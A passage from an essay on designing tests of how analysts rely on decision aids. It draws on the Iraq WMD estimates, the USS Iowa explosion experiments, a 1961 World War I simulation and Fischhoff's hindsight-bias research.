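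He and FPRI also agree that neither the British nor the American agencies reconsidered after inspectors returned in late 2002, visited suspected sites and found nothing important. Butler called this "odd". Jervis suspected that analysts had realised war was coming whatever they wrote, and had stopped looking hard at the evidence.

A later cutoff date would therefore change the warranted judgement. The size of the change depends on how thorough the search was, as with the missing photographs of Cuba and the silent devices in Egypt. Butler noted that the inspectors had time to follow up only about half of Britain's leads. If they had an even chance of finding a stockpile that existed, an estimate of 75 per cent in October should have fallen to 60 per cent when they found none. A case file that ends in March 2003 is a good test of whether people revise their estimates after a search finds nothing,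 using an aid that either counts the empty inspections as evidence or explains them away.

The policymakers provide little evidence about reliance. Paul Pillar, formerly the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East, argued that the estimate did not lead to the war. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a Duck of Minerva blog post that contrasts his case with Jervis's book, gives some of the reasons. Neither Bush nor his national security adviser read the whole estimate at the time, and the public campaign for war began before it was written. Jervis also thought that the intelligence failure did not cause the invasion. If they are right, the president agreed with the estimate but did not rely on it.

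### Why post-mortems mislead

Jervis thought the Iraq inquiries had faults that most post-mortems share, a subject he returned to in a late article, *Why Postmortems Fail*. His first complaint was hindsight. The Senate committee would obviously not have written the same report if the troops had found the weapons, although the analysts' reasoning would have been just as good or bad. The Chilcot report says at several points that its criticisms do not depend on hindsight. Jervis replied that the inquiry existed only because the war had gone badly. If Saddam had been hiding active programmes, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been too certain or had trusted poor sources.

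Politicians also had reasons to blame the intelligence. Democrats who had voted for the war could say that someone had misled them, and the Bush administration could present itself as the victim of other people's incompetence. Almost nobody in Washington had an interest in a finding that competent analysts could have reached the same wrong conclusion, and such a finding would have left no reforms to recommend.

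Jervis's complaint about method matters most to researchers who want to score participants against an inquiry's findings. Post-mortems study only failures. If an inquiry finds that the analysts all agreed with one another, it may conclude that too much agreement caused the mistake. But even if analysts agreed in nine failures out of ten, that would count against agreement only if they agreed less often when they were right. Jervis suspected that agreement is just as common in successes, since people often agree because the evidence is good. Nobody has counted, because nobody holds inquiries into correct estimates. A researcher who marks participants down for a fault identified by a commission may therefore be penalizing a habit that usually leads to correct estimates.

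Jervis was not a neutral judge either. He had been a consultant to the CIA and had chaired the panel that advises it on declassifying its history. Like everyone else who wrote about the Iraq case afterward, he also knew how it had ended. A judgement that the original reasoning was plausible is also made in hindsight, and is as hard to check as a judgement that it was foolish.

### Students rebuild the British judgement

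Students at Brunel University in London have worked through part of this case in class for years. Davies and Gustafson, who run the exercise, describe its materials in detail and use it with master's students and on courses for working professionals. The exercise takes 90 minutes to two hours. Participants decide whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, based on the information available in late 2002. Their evidence is what Butler's report disclosed about the six main agents who reported to Britain's Secret Intelligence Service on Iraqi weapons.

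The first step is to put each source in one of two columns. Four sources indicate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and two do not, so a busy official who only counted sources would have said that it did.

They then look more closely at the sources. Source 1 was reliable on other subjects but was repeating what his circle in Baghdad believed. Source 2 had a good record, but his reports on weapons mostly repeated what others had told him. One of them, Source 3, had links to opposition groups and was apparently behind the notorious claim that Iraq could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes. Sources 4 and 5 were reliable, and their reports were less worrying. Source 6 was new and still being evaluated.

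Students grade each report with the Admiralty Code, a standard scheme that uses a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the report's likely truth, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with 6 for "cannot be judged". They add up the numbers in each column, and the case with the lower total is favored. In a typical result, Source 2 is excluded, the case for weapons scores 3 + 4 + 6 = 13, and the case against scores 2 + 2 = 4, so the matrix reverses the verdict in favor of the case against weapons.

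Adding up the grades is a useful exercise in source criticism but a bad formula, because three excellent reports graded 2 would total 6 and rank below a single poor report graded 5. Davies and Gustafson want students to find this flaw for themselves and try averages instead. Here the averages still favour "no weapons", by 2 to about 4.3. The grade of 6 is also a problem, because the code uses it for a report that nobody can assess, while the sum treats it as worse than a report that is probably false. Without Source 6, the averages are 2 and 3.5. Sources 4 and 5 also seem to have said that Iraq was preparing to make weapons quickly once sanctions ended, which is consistent with having no stockpile but is not evidence that none existed.

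Finally, the class enters the evidence into a free program for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The result is usually again that Iraq did not have the weapons, but it is often less clear-cut, and sometimes it supports the opposite conclusion. Davies and Gustafson are happy with that, because they want students to learn how to weigh sources, understand how such software uses their ratings, and stop assuming that the analysts of 2002 were fools.

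They do not report how many classes reached each answer, or compare students who used a matrix with those who did not. They say that the exercise limits hindsight, but the students know that nobody found any weapons, and instructions to ignore what the service learned after the war cannot make them forget it. Some of the descriptions also give away the answer by including findings from the post-war checks, such as that Sources 4 and 5 "continued to be judged as reliable".

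The exercise could become a reliance test with fairly little extra work. Each student would give a probability before seeing the matrix and another afterwards. Some would see a matrix with an error, such as counting Source 2 and Source 3 as independent. The better students should reject the flawed matrix.

### From 90 per cent to 65

Suppose an analyst reads the file for 1 October 2002 and puts the chance that Iraq has a stockpile of chemical weapons at 90 per cent, about what "high confidence" suggests. The aid says 60, and the analyst moves to 65. The weight of advice is

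$$\frac{65 - 90}{60 - 90} \approx 0.83$$

so the analyst went most of the way to the aid's figure.

Iraq turned out to have no substantial stockpile, so lower probability estimates were more accurate. Moving towards the aid's figure reduced the analyst's squared error from 0.81 to 0.42, and adopting that figure in full would have reduced it to 0.36. The analyst moved in the right direction, but not quite far enough. Yes-or-no measures of reliance would exclude this trial, because the analyst and the aid both wrongly put the probability above 50 per cent throughout.

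Jervis gave no figure for the warranted judgement, but he thought the case would win a civil suit and lose a criminal trial, which puts the probability between 50 and about 90 per cent. The analyst started out too certain by this standard, but the final estimate of 65 is within the range, as is the aid's 60. Stopping at 75 would have been just as good. An analyst who ignored the aid and dropped to 10 would score very well on the outcome but poorly by Jervis's standard. The wording of the question also matters, because Jervis had a small stockpile in mind. If the question specifies 100 tonnes or more, 65 may be too high even by his standard.

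Judged by the Silberman-Robb commission's findings, the analyst moved in the right direction and became less wrong. It is unclear whether 65 was low enough. The commission thought the agencies should have come "much closer" to the truth, which suggests a lower figure, but it also accepted their starting suspicion as reasonable. Because it cared about candour as much as accuracy, it wanted analysts to move because the evidence was thin, and to write that down, rather than only because a machine had produced a number. The weight of advice is 0.83 whether the analyst recorded the thin evidence the aid had flagged or simply followed the number, so it can't distinguish the two.

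A sceptical colleague who starts at 30 per cent, sees the same advice and moves to 55 also has a weight of advice of 0.83. Judged by the outcome, the move was a mistake, because it raises the squared error from 0.09 to 0.30, but by Jervis's judgement it was an improvement, from too low to about right. If Jervis was correct about the evidence, even the best possible aid in October 2002 would have indicated that Iraq probably had the weapons, and a test scored by outcome would penalise the sceptic for following it.

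## The explosion on the USS Iowa, 1989

On 19 April 1989, five bags of powder ignited in the open breech of a 16-inch gun on the American battleship *Iowa* during a practice shoot in the Atlantic. The explosion killed 47 sailors. Many intelligence analysts know the case from training, although no intelligence agency had been expected to foresee the explosion. M. D. Jones's 1998 handbook *The Thinker's Toolkit* uses it as the main practice problem for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), and two research teams have since built controlled experiments on it.

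Nobody has established what set off the powder on the *Iowa*, while the Cuban, Israeli and Iraqi cases each include at least some questions with firm answers. The first of the two teams chose the *Iowa* case partly because the cause is unknown.

### From sabotage to "no certain answer"

To load a 16-inch gun, the crew used a powered rammer to push in the shell and then the powder bags behind it. They were supposed to move the bags slowly and stop well short of the shell. That morning the rammer pushed the bags too far, which investigators call an overram.

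Rear Admiral Richard Milligan, who led the Navy's first inquiry, reported on 15 July 1989 that he had found no accidental cause. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy*, he concluded that a "wrongful intentional act" had caused the explosion and that Clayton Hartwig, the dead captain of the gun's crew, had "most probably" committed it. The head of the Navy, Admiral Carlisle Trost, endorsed the finding on 31 August, and the Navy presented it to reporters a week later. Suspicion of Hartwig had begun with his life insurance policy, which named a shipmate as beneficiary, though he had taken it out more than two years earlier. One sailor implicated him under interrogation and then recanted, but the Navy kept citing the statement.

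The physical evidence was residue on the shell. *Battleships* (1991), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how the Navy's explanation of the residue changed. Technicians first thought it came from an electronic timer. By October 1989 they had dropped that idea and proposed a chemical device made of calcium hypochlorite, brake fluid and steel wool.

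The Navy also relied on an FBI psychological profile of Hartwig. Twelve psychologists reviewed the profile for Congress, and their criticisms helped turn a House committee against it, according to Poythress, Otto and colleagues in *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident*. In March 1990 a House panel decided that the Navy had not proved its case. The panel did not think a court could have convicted Hartwig, but added that there would always be a case against him by "the more subjective standards of history" (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

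Meanwhile the GAO had asked Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, to check the Navy's technical work. On 24 May 1990 Sandia's scientists were dropping real powder bags to imitate an overram when the eighteenth test exploded. The Navy reopened its inquiry. Sandia's final report, published as GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), found the same steel wool and chemicals on the shells from the two neighbouring guns, which had not exploded. It concluded that there was "no explicit physical evidence" of a chemical device and that a high-speed overram was "a possible cause". A fast ram can crack loose pellets at the end of one bag, and the hot fragments can ignite the black powder in the next. About one set of five bags in six had the sensitive arrangement of pellets, and a fast overram would set off about one sensitive set in eleven:

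$$0.166 \times 0.087 \approx 0.0144$$

A fast overram with this powder had about a 1 in 70 chance of causing an explosion, though given the statistical uncertainty the chance could have been as high as 1 in 16. Sandia could not establish how fast the rammer had been moving.

Trost's successor, Admiral Frank Kelso, withdrew the accusation on 17 October 1991. He said there was no "clear and convincing proof" against Hartwig, offered the family "sincere regrets" and admitted that the Navy had "no certain answer". Deseret News' *Navy's apology pleases father of gunner blamed in ship blast* (1991) described this as an apology for wrongly accusing Hartwig, but Kelso's words were narrower. He also did not accept Sandia's explanation. He maintained that much of the expert evidence still indicated there was no plausible accidental cause, though he said the Navy had found no evidence of an intentional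 one.

### The MITRE experiment

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation MITRE, tested whether people's existing beliefs affect how they judge new evidence, and whether ACH reduces the problem. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly given people fewer than ten items of evidence. One exception, from 1989, gave pairs of Army intelligence analysts 45 reports about where an enemy would attack, and most pairs became more confident in their first guess, whatever it was. The 2004 study used a similar design.

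They recruited 24 employees of a large research corporation. Twelve had worked as intelligence analysts, for between one and 18 years. The researchers randomly assigned 12 participants to use ACH and 12 to work without it, and ran the whole experiment by email. Everyone read an introduction to the ship and its guns and then 60 items of evidence, mostly a paragraph each, in four rounds of 15. After each round they divided 100 points among three explanations:

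- An unqualified crewman rammed the powder bags too fast or too far.
- Friction built up static electricity, and a spark lit the powder.
- Hartwig hid an incendiary device between the bags.

The ACH group first completed a tutorial with instructions to concentrate on evidence against each explanation. They then filled in a table as they read, rating every item of evidence against all three explanations from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for). The other group read the evidence and filled in the same table only after giving their final answer.

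Because the cause is unknown, there was published evidence for all three explanations, and the researchers could decide which would look strongest at each stage. They rated a larger pool of items independently and threw out any that they disagreed about or that bore on more than one explanation. That left 41 items that counted for or against one explanation and 19 that counted for none. They then put the items in an order that favoured overram and Hartwig early on:

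| Researchers' own ratings, added up | Overram | Friction | Hartwig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for, rounds 1 and 2 | 7.75 | 5 | 8.25 |
| Evidence for, rounds 3 and 4 | 4.25 | 6 | 4.25 |
| Evidence against, rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence against, rounds 3 and 4 | 4.75 | 2 | 4.75 |

By the end, friction had 11 points for it and 2 against. The other two explanations, overram and Hartwig, had about 12 for and almost 5 against. The researchers thought friction was now the most likely explanation, and that someone who still favoured overram or Hartwig might be anchored, meaning stuck on an early belief.

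### Early beliefs and later evidence

Overram ranked first in both groups at the end. Average confidence in friction rose from 22.9 points after the first round to 31.6 after the last in the ACH group, and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 in the other group. The difference favored ACH but was not statistically significant. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 42 points to a gain of 40.

Cheikes and colleagues called their evidence of anchoring weak, because participants who disagreed with the researchers' ratings may have been responding sensibly to the evidence as they saw it. The history of the case is another reason for caution. Sandia, which ran the main outside investigation, had judged the chance that friction or static electricity caused the explosion to be negligible. The evidence file therefore favoured an explanation that Sandia had nearly ruled out, and participants who stayed with overram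 were closer to Sandia's view than those who changed their minds.

The results on confirmation bias were clearer. For each explanation, the researchers correlated participants' confidence after one round with their ratings of the next round's evidence about it. The correlation was 0.31, when it should have been about 0 if beliefs had no effect on ratings. Only 14 of 984 ratings had the opposite sign from the researchers'. Participants usually agreed on whether an item supported an explanation or counted against it, but they gave it more weight if it supported the explanation they favoured, for example a 2 where similar evidence for a rival got a 1.

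The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, too small a difference to mean much. Splitting the participants by experience gave a more striking result:

| Correlation between belief and later ratings | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked as intelligence analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| Had not | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

ACH appeared to help the novices a great deal but not the analysts. If this is right, a researcher who tests an aid on students could badly overestimate how much it would help an intelligence agency.

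However, the 0.77 comes from only five people. Each supplied nine pairs of numbers, and the significance test treated all 45 pairs as independent observations, which makes the finding look firmer than it is. Unlike the ACH users, people without ACH rated the evidence after reaching a conclusion, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit it. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign of this, but they checked only the experienced analysts, and the apparent benefit was among the novices.

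Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, add that some people in the comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it, and that nobody checked whether the ACH group applied the method properly.

Participants also reported on the MITRE questionnaire how much they already knew about the explosion. The analysts and the novices did not differ on average, but the researchers did not report whether people who knew more answered differently. Prior knowledge could affect the main result, because someone who remembered Sandia's tests would favour overram from the first round and rate later evidence for it highly. In the correlation, this would look like bias, even though the belief was reasonable and came from outside the file.

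### Groups that agree with themselves

*The CACHE Study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) reused the case to test a collaborative version of ACH. The 27 participants were mostly students with no knowledge of the subject. Each read 80 items of evidence in four blocks of 20. The full set supported the three explanations about equally, so an unbiased reader should have ended with roughly 33 per cent on each.

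The researchers gave every participant a favourite explanation by assigning them a role as an expert from the Navy, Sandia or the FBI and showing them the strongest evidence for that explanation first. After the first block, participants gave it an average probability of 58 per cent. Some then worked alone, while others worked in groups of three, where they could chat and see one another's tables. The members of each group had been given either different favourites or the same one. The average probability for the original favourite fell to 41 per cent among people working alone and 47 per cent in mixed groups, but rose to 72 per cent in groups whose members shared a favourite.

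The later study is a better test of early beliefs than MITRE's. The MITRE participants all saw the evidence in the same order, so the researchers had to judge how much their beliefs should have changed. In the later study, people assigned different favoured explanations saw the same 80 items in different orders. If their final answers still depended on the explanation they had been assigned, something other than the evidence was responsible, regardless of what caused the explosion. Role-playing may have been part of the cause, since a student told to act as an FBI expert might defend the FBI's theory out of politeness to the experimenter. There were also only three like-minded groups, and their members influenced one another, so the 72 per cent rests on less evidence than nine people working separately would provide.

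Everyone in the study used ACH, so the study cannot show that ACH caused the improvement among people working alone. Mixed groups did no better than individuals. In *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, a report on the project that developed the software, Pirolli (2006) suggested that the effort of collaborating had cancelled out the benefits of collaboration.

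Convertino and colleagues also wrote, incorrectly, that the Navy favoured overram and Sandia favoured friction. The Navy had blamed Hartwig, and Sandia had pointed to overram. The mistake matters little in a study of group behaviour among people who don't know the case. In a reliance test, however, a participant who knows the case could distrust an aid that cites "Sandia" in support of friction, and the researcher would record that justified distrust as a failure to take advice.

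### Measuring reliance without knowing the cause

ACH, like the matrix in the Iraq classroom exercise, organises the user's own ratings. If an aid instead produced its own conclusion about the *Iowa* explosion, a researcher could measure how far analysts moved towards that conclusion. The researcher could not judge whether they were right to do so, because the cause is not known and there is no agreed reading of the evidence.

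Dhami and colleagues gave 50 British analysts an invented problem about which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They supplied all the probabilities, so Bayes' theorem gave a best answer. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose it, as did eight of the 24 others who gave a scorable answer, so ACH had not made them noticeably more accurate. Neither *Iowa* experiment could have tested accuracy about the cause of the explosion in this way, because there was no known answer to check against.

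An unresolved case can still show that some people relied on an aid when it was wrong. A researcher could give everyone the same file but tell half of them that the aid's verdict was that overram caused the explosion, and the other half that Hartwig did. At most one of those verdicts is true, so if both halves move equally far towards the advice, many people have followed wrong advice, even though nobody knows which half those people were in.

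The aid can also make reasoning mistakes that participants could catch. Sandia's figure is a 1 in 70 chance that a fast overram would cause an explosion. The aid might misread it as the chance that an overram caused this explosion, and conclude that sabotage was far more likely. Comparing the explanations also requires knowing how common each cause is. Suppose that a crew makes a fast overram once in 10,000 loadings, and that a sailor plants a working bomb once in 10 million loadings. Before any other evidence is considered, an explosion would then be about 14 times as likely to come from an overram as from a bomb.

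Some narrower questions about the *Iowa* have firm answers. With a cutoff date of 7 September 1989, a researcher could ask whether a fast overram can ignite this kind of powder. The Navy had concluded that impact and compression played no part in the explosion, so an aid that repeated its view would answer "no". Later full-scale tests showed that a fast overram can ignite the powder. If the file described the Navy's overram tests, a careful participant would have a reason to doubt the aid's answer, because the bags in those tests contained mostly wooden pellets.

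## Participants who recognise the case or know how it ended

A reliance test built on an old case works only if the participants do not know how the case ended. This is hard to arrange with intelligence analysts, because they study the famous failures in training. An analyst who reads that two allied armies are exercising on a third country's borders may recognise the lead-up to the October 1973 war and answer from memory. The people who build and score the test nearly always know the ending too.

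### The crisis of 1914 without its names

*An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes two trial runs held at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961 under a contract with the US Navy. Students played the leaders of five countries that stood for the great powers of 1914, and messengers carried notes between them. Serbia had no players. The game was a version of the Inter-Nation Simulation, developed by the political scientist Harold Guetzkow and his colleagues, in which people make the decisions and rules determine many of the consequences.

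The Hermanns used a chronology of documents that researchers at Stanford had compiled, covering 28 June 1914, the day of the assassination in Sarajevo, to 6 August. They drew on it to prepare a history of the imaginary world, statements of each country's domestic and foreign policy, and diplomatic messages with the real identities masked. The messages contained no explicit geography, so players could not learn from them that one power lay between two hostile ones, as Germany did. The Hermanns also collected maps from the players to see how close they placed friends and enemies, but the results were too ambiguous to use.

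The Hermanns turned each leader into a personality sketch. They chose people who had influenced the decisions and had left enough material behind. They included Philippe Berthelot, although he was only an official, because France's president and premier were away in Russia that July and the acting foreign minister relied on him. Emperor Franz Joseph was an obvious candidate for Austria-Hungary, but he was old and recovering from an illness, so they chose the army chief, Conrad, who was better documented than the other key figures. They coded each man's traits from a very small sample of material and did not check whether a second coder would have agreed, so the sketches may misrepresent the leaders as well as disguise them.

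A questionnaire then listed historical situations and asked how closely the game resembled each. Six of the nine messengers reported a similarity to the First World War, as did some of the players. The Hermanns thought the messengers might have noticed more because they had an overall view of events.

With only nine people, the true share of messengers who would see the resemblance could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly nine in ten. But the messengers are more relevant than the players to anyone rebuilding an intelligence case, because an analyst with a full evidence file, like a messenger, sees the whole situation.

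The Hermanns found several faults in their own question. They could not say how far apart "exactly alike" and "somewhat alike" were. Most participants ticked several events, so it was unclear whether the game resembled 1914 more than, say, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. The printed list may have prompted participants to think of the First World War, and an open question might have drawn fewer mentions of it. Near the end of one run, a messenger also seems to have suggested the parallel to several other people.

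The questionnaire also left out when each person noticed the resemblance, which is probably the worst omission. A student who thinks of 1914 at the start may play the whole crisis differently, but will give the same answer as one who played fairly and thought of it only on seeing the list.

Recognition was especially awkward here because the runs were meant to test the simulation. Thorson (1974) explains in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project* that the Hermanns wanted to know whether it would produce events like those of 1914, which would count in its favour. A player who recognises the case can steer towards war because it happened or away from it because of its consequences, and either choice makes the run a poor test of the simulation.

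Thorson also doubted whether matching history was the right standard. If the chain of events that led to war in 1914 had only a 30 per cent chance of happening, a simulation that reproduced it every time would match the record perfectly and still be a bad model of the crisis. The same objection applies to a participant who recognises a case and answers "95 per cent", because that answer can be close to the known outcome and still be a bad estimate of how likely it was.

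The Hermanns wrote that two runs could only illustrate a method, and that they published partly because the Navy had run out of copies of the original report and nobody had done a fuller study.

### Four endings for one war

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing the outcome of a case affects people's judgement of it. Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, brought this research to intelligence readers in a 1978 article, which CIA (1999) republished as a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*.

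In Fischhoff's experiment, participants read a summary of a historical event, about 150 words long. One event was the little-known war between the British in India and the Gurkhas, which began in 1814. Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a military stalemate with a peace settlement, and a military stalemate without one. There were five groups of 20 people, one of which was not told how the event ended. The other four read the same summary with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and each group was told a different one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been and rated how relevant each fact in the summary was to that judgement.

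| Outcome | Average probability, no ending given | Average probability, told that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |

The British won. Readers who knew this rated a British victory more likely than uninformed readers did, and readers who believed the Gurkhas had won rated a Gurkha victory more likely by just as much. The false endings make the experiment convincing because those readers' higher estimates can't be explained by the true outcome having been foreseeable. Over six such experiments, with 547 people and 2,188 estimates, learning an outcome roughly doubled its perceived probability.

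The odds formula from the CIA's Cuban replay gives a way to compare this shift with ordinary evidence. For a British victory, knowing the ending multiplied the odds by

$$\frac{0.572/0.428}{0.338/0.662} \approx 2.6$$

and for a Gurkha victory by about 2.3. In the Cuban replay, the remark about the "buckle in this belt" multiplied the odds by about 1.2 after the discount for its doubtful source. Nearly five such remarks would be needed to match one sentence about how a war ended.

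The ending also changed which facts readers thought relevant. This is a serious problem for anyone building an evidence file, because they choose documents largely by judging what is relevant. Participants can discount a report that the builder overrated, but they can't correct for one missing from the file.

Fischhoff's readers could not undo the effect of knowing the ending when asked to. In some versions, he asked them to answer as if they did not know it, or as other people who did not know it would, and the results were little different. Their guesses about other people were virtually the same as their own answers. So a historian who is asked what a reasonable analyst would have thought in September 1962 may attribute their own hindsight to the analyst.

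### What people remember having thought

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth ran a related experiment on events that had not yet happened. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they listed fifteen possible outcomes for each trip, and 119 people gave a probability for each one. Later, without warning, the researchers asked the same people to recall or reconstruct their figures as accurately as they could. They then asked them which of the events had taken place.

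After three to six months, 84 per cent of participants showed the bias for events they believed had happened, remembering higher probabilities than they had really given. For events they believed had not happened, they remembered figures that were too low, though by less. Both errors were smaller among people who had to think back only two weeks. (The 84 per cent is a count of people, and does not tell us how many points their memories had moved.)

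Fischhoff and Beyth sorted the events by what people believed had happened. Their result, together with the false endings in the Gurkha experiment, suggests that a participant who mistakes the case for another could be misled as badly as one who recognises it correctly. For example, the Egyptian and Syrian preparations of May 1973 resemble those of October. Someone who mistakes a masked file from May for one from October may wrongly expect war because they remember the war that began in October.

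A later series of experiments, which Fischhoff reported in 1976, most closely matches the situation of a participant who recognises a case and tries to be honest about it. About 320 people answered 75 factual questions from almanacs and encyclopedias and estimated the probability that each answer was right. One group later saw 25 of the same questions with the correct answers circled and had to reproduce their earlier responses. Another group saw 25 new questions of similar difficulty, also with the correct answers marked, and had to respond as they would have without being told the answers.

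The group with new questions erred more. They gave the correct answer a higher probability than uninformed people could reasonably be expected to give it on 19 of the 25 items in one session and 20 of 25 in another. If errors were equally likely in both directions, 19 or more of the 25 would fall on that side in fewer than one in a hundred sessions.

People misremember what they used to think, and they are worse at imagining what they would have thought without knowing the outcome. An analyst who recognises the case on the first page of the file has never judged it without that knowledge, so has no earlier opinion to remember and can only imagine one.

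### Analysts, readers and overseers

Heuer applied these results to three groups who look back on intelligence work. Analysts remember their old estimates as closer to the truth than they were, and so overrate their past judgement. Officials who read intelligence reports feel they already knew most of the contents, and so underrate what they learned. Overseers who hold post-mortems, such as congressional committees and agency managers, overrate how foreseeable the event was. Heuer concluded that analysts' judgements are worse than analysts think but better than other people believe.

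The error that Heuer found in readers is directly relevant to reliance, since people also read and absorb an aid's advice. If a researcher showed analysts the advice first and then asked what they would have said without it, many would probably name a figure near the advice and sincerely report that it had hardly influenced them. Fallible advice may influence people less than the definite answers that Fischhoff's participants had learned. Still, this is a strong reason to collect the first judgement before showing the advice, and never to reconstruct it later.

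Heuer had little evidence about real analysts because the published experiments used students. He found several analysts who had made numerical forecasts on two very different subjects, where the outcome was clear, and asked them to recall their forecasts. By his own account, the conditions were far from ideal and the results were not clear-cut, although they leaned in the expected direction. He also expected professionals to be more biased than students, because their careers and self-esteem depend on having been right. That is plausible, but his exercise was too small and its results too unclear to justify correcting an analyst's score.

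His account of overseers gives experimental support to Jervis's complaint about the Iraq inquiries. Like Fischhoff's informed readers, the members of the Agranat Commission and of the Senate committee already knew the outcome. Jack Davis, who taught a CIA course on intelligence successes and failures for a decade, made a similar point in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. He thought critics overestimate how well they would have handled the problem themselves. According to Davis, analysts' own leaders criticise them sharply even for missing welcome surprises, such as the collapse of the East German government, though the public rarely hears about it.

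Some criticisms of analysts are still fair. Heuer proposed that overseers ask themselves whether the opposite outcome would have been predictable from the same information. In the Iraq case, analysts explained away photographs that contradicted Curveball, which would have been a mistake even if the invading troops had found 300 tonnes of chemical agent. The criticism that analysts failed to imagine Saddam was bluffing does depend on the outcome, because nobody would have faulted them for it if the troops had found the chemical agent.

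### What weakens hindsight

Warnings do not seem to help. The researchers briefed one group of participants on the bias, told them about the earlier results and instructed them to compensate, but they could not. Heuer compared hindsight bias to an optical illusion, which persists after someone has explained it. Davis took the same view of warning analysts about cognitive biases in general.

Making people argue for outcomes that did not happen helps reduce the influence of knowing the real one. The National Research Council cites two studies, by Slovic and Fischhoff in 1977 and by Arkes and colleagues in 1988, in which people who knew an outcome had to explain how they would have predicted other outcomes. In the second study, physicians listed reasons why each of several possible diagnoses might have been correct, then estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing the answer.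 The Council's explanation is that people readily find reasons for what they already favour, but can produce contrary reasons if required to.

Heuer was more pessimistic, calling the biases perhaps impossible to overcome. The two accounts are compatible if people need a specific task, such as writing down three reasons for a Gurkha victory, rather than an instruction to be objective. Heuer's own remedy, the question about the opposite outcome, also gives people a specific task, though he said only that it "may help".

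The size of the improvement is less clear. Arkes and colleagues called their paper *Eliminating the hindsight bias*, but the Council writes only that the procedure reduced the bias, and gives no figure. Much of the bias may remain. In the Gurkha experiment, knowledge of the British victory added 23 points. A remedy that removed half of this would leave nearly 12 points, enough to raise a warranted judgement of 45 per cent to about 57.

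Someone building a test case can use Fischhoff's design to check how much hindsight bias remains. In the invented border crisis, two people could each choose thirty documents from the same pool of a hundred, one believing that Arvia invaded and the other that its troops went home. If they choose very different documents, their belief about the ending is affecting the selection. For a real case, the person choosing the documents should, if possible, never have heard of it. Taking interpretations from the old estimates, Zlotnick's precaution against hindsight, at least gives raters a definite task.

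### Why playing fair is not enough

Suppose Arvia did invade, and an analyst has recognised the case despite the disguise but tries to answer from the file alone. If Fischhoff's results carry over, knowing the ending will still shift the analyst's first judgement towards invasion. The table uses the factor of 2.6 from the Gurkha experiment and two analysts who both always move three tenths of the way towards whatever the aid advises, a weight of advice of 0.3.

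| | Case not recognised | Case recognised |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid correctly says 75%** | | |
| First judgement | 30% | 53% |
| Final judgement | 44% | 60% |
| Yes-or-no score | Rejected right advice | Trial not counted |
| **Aid wrongly says 10%** | | |
| First judgement | 55% | 76% |
| Final judgement | 42% | 56% |
| Yes-or-no score | Accepted wrong advice | Kept own right answer |

Recognising the case has removed one failure from the count and turned the other into a success, although neither analyst has become better at telling good advice from bad. The weight of advice is 0.3 in all four cases only because the example fixes it at that value.

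Recognising the case would probably also change how an analyst weighs the aid's advice. Fischhoff's readers found different facts relevant once they knew the ending. If the case ended in an invasion, an aid that predicted one will tend to point to the facts that now look important, so its reasoning will seem sound, while an aid that predicted calm will seem to have missed the obvious. The analyst would then follow right advice and reject wrong advice, sincerely believing that they were judging the argument on its merits, and the test would count this as appropriate reliance.

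Some participants will overcorrect for what they know or suspect. An analyst who suspects that the case is October 1973 may first put the chance of war at 10 per cent, to avoid cheating, and then feel free to move to 70 when the aid predicts war. In the results, this looks exactly like accepting correct advice.

If the same share of participants recognise the case with the aid as without it, the comparison between the groups is fair. But participants who know the answer have little to gain from the aid, so even with random assignment its benefit will look smaller than it is.

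Hindsight can also bias the panel that sets the warranted judgement. If uninformed readers put the chance of invasion at 25 per cent, the Gurkha factor would raise the figure to about 46 per cent among panel members who recognise the case. If half the panel recognised it, the average would be about 36 per cent, and every participant would be measured against that inflated standard.

All of these figures use a shift that Fischhoff measured in people who read 150 words and one sentence about the ending. An analyst with a hundred pages of reports may stick more closely to the evidence, or may find more in it that fits the known ending.

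### Masking and the knowledge it removes

The usual defence is to change the names, places and dates, but the messengers of 1961 show its limits. The Hermanns removed the names and the geography but had to keep the alliances, the ultimatums and the order of events, because these made up the crisis. With further changes, the known outcome may not fit the altered case. If a builder replaces the Suez Canal with an open plain, the photographs of crossing equipment are no longer evidence of a coming attack, and it is no longer clear that "war" is the right answer.

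Dates present the same difficulty. An analyst might well expect Israel to be off its guard on Yom Kippur, so leaving the date out of the file removes a piece of evidence. But if the file mentions even a national day of fasting, many readers will recognise the case.

The most serious drawback of disguising a case is that participants can't use regional knowledge. The people who assessed Khrushchev's intentions in 1962 included specialists who had spent years studying how Soviet leaders behaved. A participant who reads about "Country A" and its cautious chairman has only two pages of background, written by someone who knows what the chairman did next. In the 1960s, critics of the Inter-Nation Simulation similarly objected that it left out historical and geographical constraints and relied on inexperienced players.

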